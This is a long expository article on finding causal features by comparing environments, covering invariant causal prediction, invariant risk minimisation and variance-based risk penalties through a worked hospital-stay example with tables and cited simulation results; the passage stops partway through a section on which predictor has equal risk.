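# Finding causal features by comparing environments: variance tests and invariant risk minimisation

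## Environments, interventions and the relationship that stays fixed

In statistics and machine learning, causal feature identification from several environments means using data from different settings to determine which features cause an outcome and which are merely correlated with it. The usual approach assumes that a cause keeps its relationship to the outcome when the setting changes, whereas an accidental correlation often does not. Several methods use this assumption, but they differ in what they require to stay constant.

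*From Training to Deployment* (Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example, a hospital's model for predicting which patients will return after discharge. Its accuracy is 88% on that hospital's own data and 62% at a partner hospital. The model relies on the day of the week, which was informative at the first hospital because weekend triage concentrated the more severe cases. Standard checks on that hospital's data would therefore not have exposed the problem. Under a different triage policy, the day of the week no longer carries information about readmission.

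### Terms

An *environment* is a setting whose data has its own joint distribution of features and outcome. Each of the two hospitals is an environment. Bühlmann notes in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) that countries and blocks of consecutive years in an economic series can also be environments.

A *structural causal model* is a set of equations, each of which generates one variable from its direct causes and an independent noise term. Suppose the outcome Y is the number of days a patient stays in hospital. The severity of the patient's illness on admission affects the stay directly, so it is a *parent* of Y. The number of days billed to the insurer depends on the stay, so it is a *descendant* of Y, a variable that Y affects directly or through other variables. Billed days predict the stay very well without causing it, which makes them a *spurious feature*. The day of the week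 in the readmission model is spurious for a different reason, namely that the triage policy ties it to severity.

An *intervention* replaces one or more of the equations. It may set a variable to a chosen value (a "do-intervention") or keep the equation and alter its noise, for example by doubling the noise. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) cover both kinds in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, and they also apply the word to changes that nobody controlled precisely or can locate. In this sense, a hospital that switches to a sloppier billing contractor has intervened on billed days, even if nobody thought of the switch as an experiment.

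Comparing environments helps only if some equations stay the same across them. *Modularity* is the assumption that no environment changes the equation or the noise that generates Y. Patients may be sicker at one hospital and bills less accurate at another, but equally ill patients must have the same distribution of lengths of stay at both. The assumption fails if one hospital adopts a treatment that gets people home sooner. It also fails, less visibly, when an unmeasured cause of Y differs between the hospitals. If older patients stay longer at any given severity and nobody recorded age, then age is part of the noise of Y, and a hospital with an older population has different noise.

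Methods differ in what they require to stay fixed across environments. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) requires less than modularity. The average of Y given its parents must stay the same, but the variance of the noise may change within a finite range. The method of Vlontzos and colleagues requires more than modularity, because the causes must also have the same distribution in every environment. Two hospitals with different mixes of mild and severe cases can satisfy modularity but violate this stronger condition.

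### Haavelmo and autonomy

The idea comes from economics. In 1943 the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo considered a government that uses spending and taxes to hold income at a given level. To predict consumption under that policy, he changed only the equation that determines income and left the equations for consumption and investment unchanged. Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, regards this step as the basis of every current formalism of causal inference.

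A year later, in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, Haavelmo (1944) discussed the property that makes the step legitimate, which he called autonomy, a term he took from his teacher Ragnar Frisch. He used the example of a car. Speed tests on a flat, dry road would give an accurate relation between the pressure on the throttle and the car's top speed. A driver could use this relation, but it would break down as soon as any working part of the car changed. The laws of friction and thermodynamics would still hold, because they describe some parts of the mechanism whatever happens in the others. Haavelmo treated autonomy as a matter of degree. A relation derived by combining several others, which he called "confluent", is never more autonomous than the relations it combines, and is usually less so.

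Heckman and Pinto (2013), in *Causal Analysis after Haavelmo*, draw a related distinction between conditioning on a variable and fixing it. Conditioning on a long bill means looking at the patients who have long bills, and they did stay longer. Fixing the bill means rewriting it, which does not change how long the patient stays.

### The invariance condition

A set of features is an *invariant set* if, among cases with the same values of those features, the distribution of Y is the same in every environment. In the language of probability, Y is independent of the environment given the chosen features:

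Y ⫫ E | X_S

where E is the label of the environment and X_S stands for the features in the set S. Once an analyst knows the features in S, learning which hospital a patient came from adds nothing to the prediction of the stay.

Under modularity, the parents of Y always form an invariant set. Once the parents' values are fixed, only noise can change Y. This noise is independent of the parents and has the same distribution in every environment, so the distribution of Y given its parents is also the same in every environment. Peters and colleagues prove this for linear models, and Bühlmann extends it to general ones, noting that the proof is trivial. The guarantee covers the complete set of direct causes, while an incomplete set or a set of indirect causes may not be invariant. For example, smoking may lengthen hospital stays by making patients sicker, but a typical smoker's stay will differ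 between hospitals if smoking and severity are more closely associated at one of them.

An analyst looking for causes wants to reason in the other direction, from invariance to causation. According to Bühlmann, nobody had considered that direction before Peters and colleagues, and the inference does not hold in general. Sets of features other than the parents can also be invariant. In the extreme case where all the environments are identical, every set is invariant.

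### An example with three variables

A model with three variables is enough to show how the methods differ. Arjovsky and colleagues introduced a close relative of it:

- X1 = noise with variance s1
- Y = X1 + noise with variance sY
- X2 = Y + noise with variance s2

X1 is the parent of Y and X2 is its descendant. In the hospital version, X1 is severity on a scale of days, Y is the stay and X2 is the number of days on the bill, each as a deviation from its average. The variance s2 then measures how inaccurate the billing is. Let s1 = sY = 1 throughout, and let s2 be 1 at hospital A and 4 at hospital B. The move from A to B is a noise intervention on X2 and leaves the equation for Y untouched, so modularity holds. (Arjovsky and colleagues instead vary s1 and sY together, which changes the noise of Y.)

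The *risk* of a predictor is its expected loss in one environment, here the expected squared error. Least squares picks the linear predictor with the lowest risk. To see what it does with both features, subtract X1 from everything. What remains of Y is its own noise. What remains of X2 is that same noise plus the billing error. The best linear guess at the noise of Y is therefore the remainder of X2, scaled down by the share of its variance that comes from Y:

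weight on X2 = sY / (sY + s2)

The remaining weight, s2 / (sY + s2), is on X1, and the risk is sY·s2 / (sY + s2). The same kind of calculation gives the other rows of this table.

| Features used | Coefficients at A (s2 = 1) | Coefficients at B (s2 = 4) | Risk at A | Risk at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2 | 2 |
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| X1 and X2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

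Unlike regressing on X2 alone, regressing on X1 alone gives the same coefficient and risk in every environment. Adding X2 to the regression on X1 makes even the coefficient on X1, the true cause, change from 0.5 to 0.8 between environments. In Haavelmo's terms, the weight sY / (sY + s2) is confluent because it mixes the equation for Y with the equation for X2, so a change in either one shifts it.

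The top row shows that a predictor that uses no features is also perfectly stable, because the overall distribution of stays is the same at A and B. Arjovsky and colleagues make the same point about their version, that not every invariance is interesting. A method therefore has to look for more than constancy across environments.

### Naming causes and predicting well

People use data of this kind to identify the causes of Y or to predict Y well in an environment they have no data from yet. The literature often conflates these two aims.

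Ordinary training pursues neither directly. It minimises the average loss over the pooled data, a procedure known as *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM). With equal numbers of patients from A and B, ERM gives X2 a weight of 2/7, about 0.29, and X1 a weight of 0.71. This is wrong as an account of causes, since X2 causes nothing, but it predicts better than X1 alone at both hospitals, with a risk of 0.59 at A and 0.84 at B. At a third hospital its risk would be (25 + 4·s2)/49, which stays below 1 until s2 reaches 6. Dropping the billing data therefore makes sense for forecasting only if one expects a hospital with s2 above 6, though anyone looking for the cause should drop it regardless.

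The two aims coincide in a limiting case. Bühlmann shows that in a linear model the causal coefficients minimise the largest risk over all environments that leave the equation for Y unchanged. We can see why in the example, where any nonzero weight on X2 exposes the predictor to unlimited error if s2 can grow without limit. Arjovsky and colleagues use the same argument, with an environment that sets X2 to a million. But this guarantee is against the worst case, and a hospital group that opens another site with the same billing software has little reason to give up accuracy for it.

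Evidence from real data suggests that restricting a model to causal variables can reduce its predictive accuracy. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines*, a 2023 paper on rule-based classifiers, cites Hardt and Kim for this finding.

*When Shift Happens* (2025) describes recent benchmarks on real tabular data in which standard methods, such as boosted trees and simple neural networks, consistently match or outperform IRM and V-REx, two methods that penalise variation across environments. It notes that most features in such tables are causes of the outcome, which leaves little spurious signal to remove. Because these benchmarks measure prediction, a model that relies on a descendant of Y can outscore a method that identified the causes correctly.

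### Tests and penalties

The methods also differ in their output. A test produces a decision about a hypothesis, with an error rate. Suppose the hypothesis is that the coefficient on X2 alone is the same at both hospitals. The analyst calculates how far apart the two estimates could fall by chance if that were true, and rejects the hypothesis if the gap is larger. At the 5% level, a valid test rejects a true hypothesis at most one time in twenty, but this doesn't limit how often it misses a real difference. With 10 patients per hospital, the gap between 2/3 and 1/3 is about 1.6 standard errors and the test will miss it more often than not, but with 100 per hospital the gap is five standard errors and the test will almost always detect it.

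In the penalty approach, the modeller adds a term to the training loss that grows as some quantity varies across environments, or as the predictor falls short of the best one for each environment. This term is multiplied by a strength λ, so training trades off low error against stability, and λ = 0 gives ERM. The result is a model, without an estimate of how likely it is that a given feature is a cause. Arjovsky and colleagues see an advantage in using a penalty because, if the data are only approximately invariant, it should still return an approximately invariant predictor, whereas a test with a threshold must accept or reject. However, the modeller has to choose λ, and that choice can determine how much weight a spurious feature keeps.

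Either way, a method must settle on a quantity to hold constant. There are four main candidates.

| Quantity held constant | In the hospital example | Method | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional distribution of Y given the chosen features | The distribution of stays among equally ill patients | Invariant causal prediction (ICP) | Test |
| Risk | The expected squared error at each hospital | Variance risk extrapolation (V-REx) | Penalty |
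| Optimal predictor | The best coefficients at each hospital | Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) | Penalty |
| Model sensitivity | How far a trained model's output moves when a feature's value changes | Normalised sensitivity ratio (NSR) | Score for a finished model |

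## Testing whether the conditional distribution is the same everywhere

Invariant causal prediction (ICP) tests every set of features for invariance and returns only the features that appear in every set that passes. The analyst needs to know which environment each case came from, but not how the environments differ or which variables the differences affect.

### The procedure

In the linear version, which Peters and colleagues introduced, the hypothesis for a set of features S is that one equation describes Y in every environment:

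Y = X_S·β + ε, with ε independent of X_S

In the linear case, the condition Y ⫫ E | X_S requires the coefficients β and the distribution of ε to be the same in every environment. Testing whether two distributions agree in every respect is hard, so Peters and colleagues test the weaker hypothesis that β and the variance of ε do not change. Every set that satisfies the full hypothesis also satisfies the weaker one, so testing the weaker one causes no extra false rejections. However, it does not rule out a set whose residuals (the gaps between actual and predicted outcomes) differ only in the shape of their distribution, such as many small errors and a few huge ones at one hospital and moderate errors at another.

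The procedure has four steps:

1. Take a set S and regress Y on it, using the pooled data from all environments.
2. Compare the residuals in each environment with those in all the others, using a t-test for the means and an F-test for the variances.
3. Multiply the smallest p-value of each kind by the number of environments, take twice the smaller of the two results, and reject S if this falls below a chosen level α, such as 5%.
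4. Repeat this for every set, including the empty one, and return the features that belong to every accepted set.

For the empty set, the regression is just the overall average of Y, so the test checks whether Y has the same mean and variance in every environment.

This test is approximate, because it ignores the error in the estimated coefficients. Peters and colleagues also give an exact test for Gaussian noise, which uses a method that Chow published in 1960. It leaves out one environment, fits the regression to the rest and predicts the outcomes in the environment it left out. Let D be the list of prediction errors for the n_e cases there, and let σ̂² be the residual variance in the other environments. Then, if the hypothesis holds,

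Dᵀ Σ⁻¹ D / (σ̂²·n_e)

follows an F distribution with n_e and n_rest − |S| − 1 degrees of freedom, where n_rest is the number of cases in the other environments. The matrix Σ allows for the noise in the new outcomes and for the uncertainty in the coefficients. The analyst repeats this for each environment and rejects S if any p-value falls below α divided by the number of environments. The two tests gave very similar results in the simulations of Peters and colleagues, but inverting Σ is slow in large samples.

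Pooling can hide part of a difference between environments. In the hospital example, with 100 patients per hospital, separate regressions on billed days (X2) alone give coefficients of 2/3 at A and 1/3 at B, which are five standard errors apart. The pooled regression uses a single coefficient of 0.44 and leaves residual variances of 0.81 at A and 1.41 at B, whose logarithms are only about 2.7 standard errors apart.

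In extreme cases, the residuals can have the same mean and variance in every environment even though the relationship between X and Y differs. Suppose Y rises by 2 for each unit of X in one environment and falls by 1 in the other, with the same noise and the same distribution of X around zero. The pooled slope is 0.5, so the residuals are 1.5·X plus noise in one environment and −1.5·X plus noise in the other. Their means and variances match, so the set passes the test. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* (Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen, 2017) describes this weakness and suggests also checking that the residuals are uncorrelated with the features within each environment.

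### The guarantee

If the parents of Y form an invariant set and the test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α, then with probability at least 1 − α ICP returns nothing but parents. The proof is short. Let S* be the set of parents and Ŝ the set that ICP returns. The hypothesis is true for S*, so the test accepts S* with probability at least 1 − α. Whenever it does, S* is one of the sets in the intersection, and the intersection cannot contain anything outside S*. Therefore

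P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ P(the test accepts S*) ≥ 1 − α

ICP may run thousands of tests, but it needs no correction for the number of sets because the proof relies only on the test of the true set of causes. Wrongly accepting any other set can only remove features from the answer. The guarantee limits how often ICP includes a false cause but not how often it misses a true one, so a procedure that always returned nothing would also satisfy it.

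The same argument gives confidence intervals for the causal coefficients. For each accepted set, the analyst computes an ordinary interval for each coefficient, treating the coefficient of any feature outside the set as zero. The analyst then takes the union of each coefficient's intervals over all accepted sets. The resulting intervals cover the true coefficients with probability at least 1 − 2α.

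Peters and colleagues checked the guarantee on 100 simulated scenarios with 1,000 data sets each. ICP selected a false cause in at most about 5% of the data sets, as intended, while every other method had an error rate of 40% or more in some scenarios. But ICP was the best method at finding exactly the right set of causes in only 23 scenarios, and LiNGAM, which infers causal direction from non-Gaussian noise, was the best in 54.

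### The hospital example under four changes

The table shows which sets pass, given enough data, when one or two of the variances in the example rise from 1 at hospital A to 4 at hospital B.

| What changes | No features | X1 | X2 | X1 and X2 | ICP returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s2 (billing noise) | passes | passes | fails | fails | nothing |
| s1 (spread of severity) | fails | passes | fails | passes | X1 |
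| s1 and s2 | fails | passes | fails | fails | X1 |
| sY (noise in the stay) | fails | fails | fails | fails | nothing |

When only the billing noise changes, the stays have the same distribution at both hospitals. The empty set therefore passes the test, and its intersection with {X1} is empty. The data show that billed days are not a stable predictor, but ICP provides no evidence that severity matters.

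A change in the spread of severity provides that evidence. The variance of Y rises from 2 to 5, so the empty set fails. If the billing noise stays the same, {X1, X2} passes, because its coefficients depend only on sY and s2 and are both 0.5 at each hospital. This doesn't change the result, since the intersection of {X1} and {X1, X2} is still {X1}.

A change in sY breaks modularity, and no set passes. By convention ICP then returns the empty set, as it does when only s2 changes. If the empty set passed, the analyst needs environments that differ more, but if no set passed, at least one assumption is wrong. An analyst should therefore also check whether any set passed. In their yeast study, for example, Peters and colleagues made no prediction for a gene unless at least one set had a p-value above 0.1.

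This warning is not completely reliable. If sY rises by 0.5 while s1 falls by 0.5, the overall variance of Y stays the same, so the empty set passes even though modularity fails. Bühlmann shows that every set fails in the limit of large samples when environments act directly on Y, but this result assumes faithfulness, which rules out such exact cancellations.

An analyst who believes that only a few environments break modularity can use a method proposed by Peters and colleagues. The analyst chooses a maximum number V of such environments and accepts a set of features if it is invariant across some group of environments that leaves out at most V of them. The analyst doesn't have to know which ones to leave out. The method doesn't help with only two hospitals, because dropping one leaves nothing to compare.

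According to *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* (2026), tests of invariance may also fail when some parents of Y are unobserved. But Bühlmann notes that, under faithfulness, ICP still returns only direct or indirect causes of Y with probability at least 1 − α, even if hidden variables affect both Y and the features. It might return smoking, an indirect cause, but would rarely return billed days.

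### Which sets are invariant

Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, describes the full family of invariant sets under modularity and two further conditions:

- *Parent activation*: for every set that leaves out at least one parent, the distribution of Y given that set differs between some pair of environments.
- *Descendant activation*: for every set that contains a descendant of Y, the distribution of Y given that set differs between some pair of environments.

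The invariant sets are then exactly those that contain all the parents and no descendant:

PA(Y) ⊆ S and S ∩ DE(Y) = ∅

where PA(Y) stands for the parents of Y and DE(Y) for its descendants. Such a set is invariant because, once the parents are known, no other non-descendant carries any information about Y. The two conditions rule out all other sets. They come close to assuming the conclusion, and Patel says openly that they state what the environments must reveal instead of deriving it from something weaker.

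The result shows that the parents are usually not the only invariant set. If smoking affects the stay only through severity, then {severity, smoking} is just as invariant as {severity}. But the parents are the smallest invariant set, which is also the intersection of all the invariant sets.

In the hospital example, each condition can fail separately. When only s2 changes, parent activation fails, because the empty set passes even though it leaves out X1. When only s1 changes, descendant activation fails, because {X1, X2} passes. ICP still gives the right answer in the second case, as it does whenever parent activation holds, whether or not descendant activation does. Under parent activation, every invariant set contains all the parents, and the parents are themselves an invariant set, so the intersection equals the parents.

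Descendant activation matters for methods that look for the invariant set with the best predictions. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) discusses such methods, which minimise the pooled squared error plus a penalty for violating invariance. When only s2 changes, the invariant sets are the empty set and {X1}, so such a method would choose {X1}, whereas ICP returns nothing. But when only s1 changes, it would choose {X1, X2}, which includes the billed days. The better choice between this approach and ICP therefore depends on whether the environments are more likely to have changed the causes of Y or its effects.

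Descendant activation ordinarily holds if, for each descendant, some environment changes an equation on the path from Y to that descendant. For parent activation, each parent's distribution given the other parents must shift in some environment, and the effect of the shift on Y must not cancel out. This can fail in realistic models. For example, if length of stay levels off at high severity, an environment that pushes most patients into that range can hide the effects of the other parents. Nobody can rule out such cancellation from the data alone.

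Patel tested the result on eight random models with eight features, three of them parents of Y. At a sample size of 1,000, the test accepted the parents every time and rejected every set made up of only some of them. It also accepted essentially all sets consisting of the parents plus one other non-descendant. The test got all the relevant decisions right at once, accepting the parents and rejecting every smaller set, in 38% of the models at a sample size of 500, 75% at 1,000 and 88% at 2,000.

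### Nonlinear relationships

With a linear test and curved relationships, ICP can lose its guarantee. Heinze-Deml and colleagues give an example in which it names an effect as a cause:

- Y = X1 + 0.5·X1² + noise
- X2 = 0.5·X1² − X1 + Y + noise

The environments shift X1. Substituting the equation for Y into the equation for X2 gives X2 = X1² plus the two noise terms. If we predict Y by X1 + 0.5·X2, the squared terms cancel and the residual is half the difference between the noise terms. Because both noise terms are Gaussian with the same variance, their difference is independent of their sum, and therefore of X2. The same linear regression on {X1, X2} thus fits equally well in every environment. A linear regression on X1 alone doesn't, because its best slope changes as X1 moves along the curve. Only {X1, X2} passes, so ICP returns both, although X2 is a descendant of Y.

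The example needs finely tuned coefficients. Bühlmann expects that in most cases a linear test on clearly nonlinear data would reject every set, so the method would return no features instead of wrong ones.

Heinze-Deml and colleagues compared six kinds of nonlinear test. One fits a flexible regression to the pooled data and then compares the residuals across environments, much like the linear procedure. Another predicts Y with and without the environment label and checks whether the label improves the predictions. A third predicts the environment with and without Y. Each has limitations. The second, for instance, cannot detect a change that affects only the noise variance, because the best prediction of Y stays the same. The residual comparison performed as well as the best method, or nearly as well, in all their settings, but it requires noise with constant variance.

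Heinze-Deml and colleagues cite a proof by Shah and Peters that, without further assumptions, no test of conditional independence can both control its error rate and have any useful power. A nonlinear version of ICP therefore depends on assumptions about how smooth or simple the relationships are. In simulations by Heinze-Deml and colleagues, raising the sample size from 2,000 to 5,000 made the results worse for one outcome variable. The regressions were slightly biased, and in the larger samples this bias was enough for the test to reject the true parents.

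Patel measured how often several designs reject the true parents, which is their Type I error rate. The guarantee holds only if this rate is at most α. The study used ten features, five environments and 150 simulated data sets for each of three kinds of relationship, with a nominal level of 0.05.

One natural design fits a pooled regression, groups cases with similar predicted outcomes and compares residuals between environments within each group. Its Type I error was 0.493 for linear relationships. Cases with the same prediction can have quite different features, so the comparison mixes differences in the features with differences in Y. The other natural design, the generalised covariance measure, predicts both Y and the environment from the features and tests whether the two sets of errors are correlated. It rejected the true parents every time (a Type I error of 1.000). The method fails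 when the features almost determine which environment a case came from, as they did here because the environments were so different.

The design Patel chose fits a more flexible regression, groups cases by their features and shuffles the environment labels within each group to find out how large a difference chance can produce. Its Type I error was between 0.060 and 0.087. With 150 data sets, chance could easily explain the gap between 0.060 and the intended 0.05, but 0.087 is about two standard errors above 0.05, so the guarantee holds only approximately. The design also has low power against some wrong sets. It rejected the parents plus one descendant only 28% of the time, compared with 86% for a version without the grouping. This weakness is tolerable in ICP, because accepting a set that contains all the parents never removes a parent from the intersection.

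These results suggest that environments must differ enough for wrong feature sets to fail the test, but not so much that they have few comparable cases. With too few, a test cannot distinguish whether a difference in Y comes from the features or from the way Y depends on them.

### Recovering four causes among 1,000 features

Patel then tried to find the four parents of Y among 1,000 features, using five environments. Y also had three children, which predict it well without causing it. Testing every set was impossible, so the procedure first kept the ten features most strongly associated with Y and then tested sets of up to four of these. The table gives averages over eight simulated data sets at a sample size of 2,000. Overlap is the number of features in both the selected set and the true set of parents, divided by the number in either. The lasso is a form of regression that sets many coefficients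 to zero.

| Method | Share of parents found | False features per run | Overlap with the parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's test, intersection of accepted sets | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| Patel's test, smallest accepted set | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Linear ICP | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Screening without any invariance test | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Lasso on pooled data | 1.00 | 6.00 | 0.40 |
| IRMv1 | 0.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

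Invariance testing reduced the number of false features but did not improve overlap. The lasso selected every parent but also six other features. Linear ICP selected no false features, recovering exactly the four parents in half of the runs and returning nothing in the other half. It did slightly better than the intersection from Patel's own test, even though the relationships in the simulation were mildly curved.

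At a sample size of 1,000, the intersection contained an average of 0.38 false features per run, which Patel attributes to runs in which the test rejected the true parents. The guarantee also assumes that the initial screening keeps all the parents, but here the screening kept only about 84% of them at a sample size of 2,000. Peters and colleagues allow for this risk by lowering the overall guarantee to 1 − 2α when the screening keeps all the parents with probability at least 1 − α.

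The result for IRMv1, the usable approximation of invariant risk minimisation, is hard to interpret because IRMv1 trains a predictor that weights features but does not select them. Patel does not explain how the experiment turned these weights into a selection. Picking the four largest weights would be consistent with the four false features per run, but that is a guess. The outcome had only three children, so at least one of the four false features in a typical run was neither a parent nor a child. This row is weak evidence about IRM because the selection rule is unknown and there were only eight data sets, and it does not measure how well IRM predicts.

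Another experiment varied how the environments affected the parents. When every environment shifted every parent, the overlap for the intersection was 0.41. It fell to 0.15 when each parent shifted in only one environment, and to 0.03 when no environment shifted the parents directly. ICP returned at most 0.12 false features per run in all three settings. So when parent activation fails, ICP mostly returns too few features and seldom returns wrong ones.

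### The cost of the search

With p features there are 2^p sets, or about a thousand for ten features, a million for twenty and a billion for thirty. The search can stop as soon as the accepted sets have no feature in common, or if the empty set passes, because the answer is then empty. The search therefore tends to be short when the answer is empty, but a non-empty answer generally requires testing all the sets. Peters and colleagues suggest reducing the number of sets by screening the features first or assuming a maximum number of parents. With a maximum of three parents, thirty features give 4,526 sets.

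Gu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the search in general, unless P = NP. They consider a simplified problem with two environments and linear regression, and assume unlimited data, so that the covariances are known exactly. The task is only to decide whether any set of features has regression coefficients that are the same in both environments and not all zero. They show how to translate any instance of 3SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, into this form. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies a series of conditions, each involving three of the variables. A fast method for finding invariant sets would therefore also give a fast way to solve 3SAT and every other problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

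The problem stays hard when the data determine the right answer uniquely, though the proof for that case uses a randomised translation. It also stays hard under ICP's stronger condition, that the whole conditional distribution is the same, and when every wrong set violates invariance by a wide margin. Accepting an approximate answer doesn't help in general either. In ordinary regression with many irrelevant features, the lasso gives good predictions quickly even if it selects some wrong features, but Gu and colleagues show that no fast method can guarantee a reasonable error for invariant prediction. These worst-case results do not rule out fast methods for data with a helpful structure, and they matter little for a study with ten features, where a computer can test every set.

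Gu and colleagues propose a compromise that adds a penalty on each feature's coefficient to the pooled squared error. The penalty depends on how much the predictions can vary across environments when that feature is included. To limit the computation, the analyst restricts the size of the feature sets used to calculate the penalty. With no penalty the method is ERM, and under additional conditions a large enough penalty gives the causal coefficients.

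*Bayesian Hierarchical Invariant Prediction* (Madaleno, Sand and colleagues, 2025) avoids the search by fitting a single model with all the features. Each feature has a separate coefficient in each environment, and the method selects a feature if its coefficients are clearly different from zero and close to each other. In random models with 3 to 20 variables, ICP's running time grew exponentially with the number of variables, while the new method's grew much more slowly.

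Invariance is a property of sets of features, so the shortcut of checking features one by one within the full regression can give the wrong answer if some of them are descendants of Y. In the hospital example, when only s2 changes, the coefficient on severity in the regression on both features moves from 0.5 to 0.8, so the true cause looks unstable. When only s1 changes, all the coefficients are 0.5 and the billed days look like a cause.

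### Low power and empty answers

ICP returns a parent only if the test rejects every set that leaves it out. Suppose the variance of severity is 1 at hospital A and 1.5 at hospital B, so the variance of Y rises from 2 to 2.5. With 100 patients per hospital, the difference is about 1.1 standard errors, and the test will usually accept the empty set. With 1,000 per hospital, it is about 3.5 standard errors, and ICP will usually return X1.

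The task is harder when Y has more parents, because a set containing most of them may predict Y consistently enough for the test to accept it. In the simulations of Heinze-Deml and colleagues, the average overlap with the true parents was around 0.4 for most methods. Two of the six outcome variables raised this average because they had no parents, so an empty answer was correct for them. The overlap reached about a third for an outcome with one parent, but only about a tenth for one with three.

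Madaleno and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation of how long buses wait at stops. The numbers of passengers getting on and off both affected the waiting time. ICP identified the number getting on but missed the number getting off, with both 100 and 500 observations per stop.

Strongly correlated features can also lead to an empty answer. Heinze-Deml and colleagues looked for causes of national fertility rates, using continents as environments. At the 10% level, the test accepted three sets. One contained only the mortality rate of children under five, and the other two contained infant mortality along with economic and social measures. No feature appeared in all three sets, so ICP returned no features.

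Yet every accepted set included one of the two mortality rates. Heinze-Deml and colleagues call such a pair a *defining set*, a smallest possible group of features that shares at least one member with every accepted set. By the same argument as for the original guarantee, at least one member of a defining set is a parent with probability at least 1 − α. The fertility data therefore support the claim that child mortality in some form affects fertility, if the analysis includes all the important causes and continents have no direct effect. The data cannot show which of the two rates is responsible. No defining set exists when the empty set is accepted, as it is when only the billing noise changes, because no group of features can share a member with an empty set.

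## Making the prediction error equal everywhere

Variance risk extrapolation (V-REx) trains one model on all the features, instead of searching over feature sets, and penalises differences in the model's risk between environments. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, designed it for neural networks, which have too many inputs to test every set. They mainly wanted good prediction in new environments, but they also prove that equal risks can reveal the causes of Y.

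### The variance penalty

V-REx minimises

average of R_e + λ·Var(R_e)

where R_e is the risk in environment e, and the average and variance are taken over the environments. (Krueger and colleagues add up the risks instead of averaging them, which only rescales λ.)

In the hospital example, a linear predictor b1·X1 + b2·X2 combines severity and billed days. Let N1, NY and N2 be the noise terms of X1, Y and X2. Substituting the three equations into the prediction error gives

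Y − b1·X1 − b2·X2 = (1 − b1 − b2)·N1 + (1 − b2)·NY − b2·N2

The noise terms are independent and average zero, so the expected squared error is the sum of their variances, each multiplied by its squared coefficient:

R = (1 − b1 − b2)²·s1 + (1 − b2)²·sY + b2²·s2

If only the billing noise differs, with s2 = 1 at A and 4 at B, the two risks differ by 3·b2². The penalty therefore depends only on b2, the weight on billed days. This weight falls from 0.29 under ERM to 0.26 at λ = 1, 0.19 at λ = 10, 0.11 at λ = 100 and 0.06 at λ = 1,000. The decline is slow because the variance of the risks is proportional to the fourth power of b2, so the penalty is close to zero when b2 is small.

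As λ goes to infinity, V-REx approaches the predictor with the lowest risk among those whose risk is the same in every environment, if there are any. Here that predictor uses only X1. A predictor with no features also has equal risks, but they are higher. ICP, by contrast, returns no features here.

Using X1 alone makes the error equal at both hospitals, but it predicts worse than ERM at each. Krueger and colleagues accept this lower accuracy because a predictor with equal risks should be less affected if the differences between the training environments later become more extreme.

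### Extrapolating beyond the observed environments

The reasoning behind V-REx starts from group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the highest risk in any training environment. This also protects against any mixture of those environments. The minimax version of risk extrapolation, MM-REx, goes further by allowing negative weights. It minimises the largest value of

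Σ w_e·R_e, where the weights w_e sum to 1 and none is below −k

With k = 0, this is group DRO. With k = 1 and two hospitals, the largest value is 2·R_B − R_A. Since the risk is linear in s2, this equals the risk at an imaginary hospital where s2 is 2·4 − 1 = 7. Training for that hospital gives billed days a weight of 1/8. As k grows, billing at the imaginary hospital becomes less accurate, and the weight on billed days goes to zero. In other problems, the extrapolated distribution may contain negative probabilities, so no real environment could match it.

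With two environments, MM-REx amounts to penalising the absolute difference between their risks, while V-REx penalises the squared difference. Krueger and colleagues found V-REx simpler, more stable and more effective.

The timing of the penalty matters a great deal in neural networks. If it is strong from the start, the model tends to learn a constant prediction before it has learned any useful features. If it comes too late, the network may already have memorised the training data, which makes all the training risks, and therefore their variance, close to zero whatever features it uses. In their image experiments, Krueger and colleagues got the best results by raising λ just as the model began to overfit.

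### Using the standard deviation instead

Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, replace the variance with the standard deviation:

average of R_e + λ·SD(R_e)

One reason is that the new penalty matches MM-REx more closely. For any given model and data, some λ makes the two objectives equal, and with two environments the same λ works for every model. In the example, λ = 3 corresponds to k = 1. The new penalty is proportional to the square of b2, so the weight on billed days shrinks faster as λ grows. The weight is 2/(7 + 3λ), which is 0.05 at λ = 10. With V-REx, it doesn't get that low until λ is about 1,100.

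The other reason is that λ becomes easier to interpret. If the environments are a random sample from a larger population, then for a fixed model, the average risk plus λ standard deviations is an approximate upper confidence limit for the average risk in that population. For n environments and 97.5% confidence, Xie and colleagues set λ to 1.96/√n, which is 1.13 for three environments. This relies on a large-sample approximation that is poor for so few environments. If the risks were normally distributed, the correct value would be about 3.0.

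A λ chosen this way does not remove spurious features. With two hospitals, the rule gives λ = 1.39, which leaves a weight of 0.18 on billed days. That may be sensible for someone who wants low average risk at similar hospitals, but it does not identify which features are causes.

Xie and colleagues tested the rule on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in which each style is an environment. Its accuracy was 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points higher than that of ERM, with standard deviations between runs of about 0.6 to 2.4 points. These comparisons use the best accuracy reached at any time during training, which overstates the performance of every method. Raising λ to 100 reduced accuracy below that of ERM for all four styles.

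### Which predictor has equal risk

The risk formula shows what V-REx converges to for each pattern of change. Each variance that differs between hospitals contributes a term to the difference in risk. If all the differences have the same sign, the terms cannot cancel, so the coefficient of each changing variance must be zero. In the table, the variances listed rise from 1 at A to 4 at B, and the others stay at 1.

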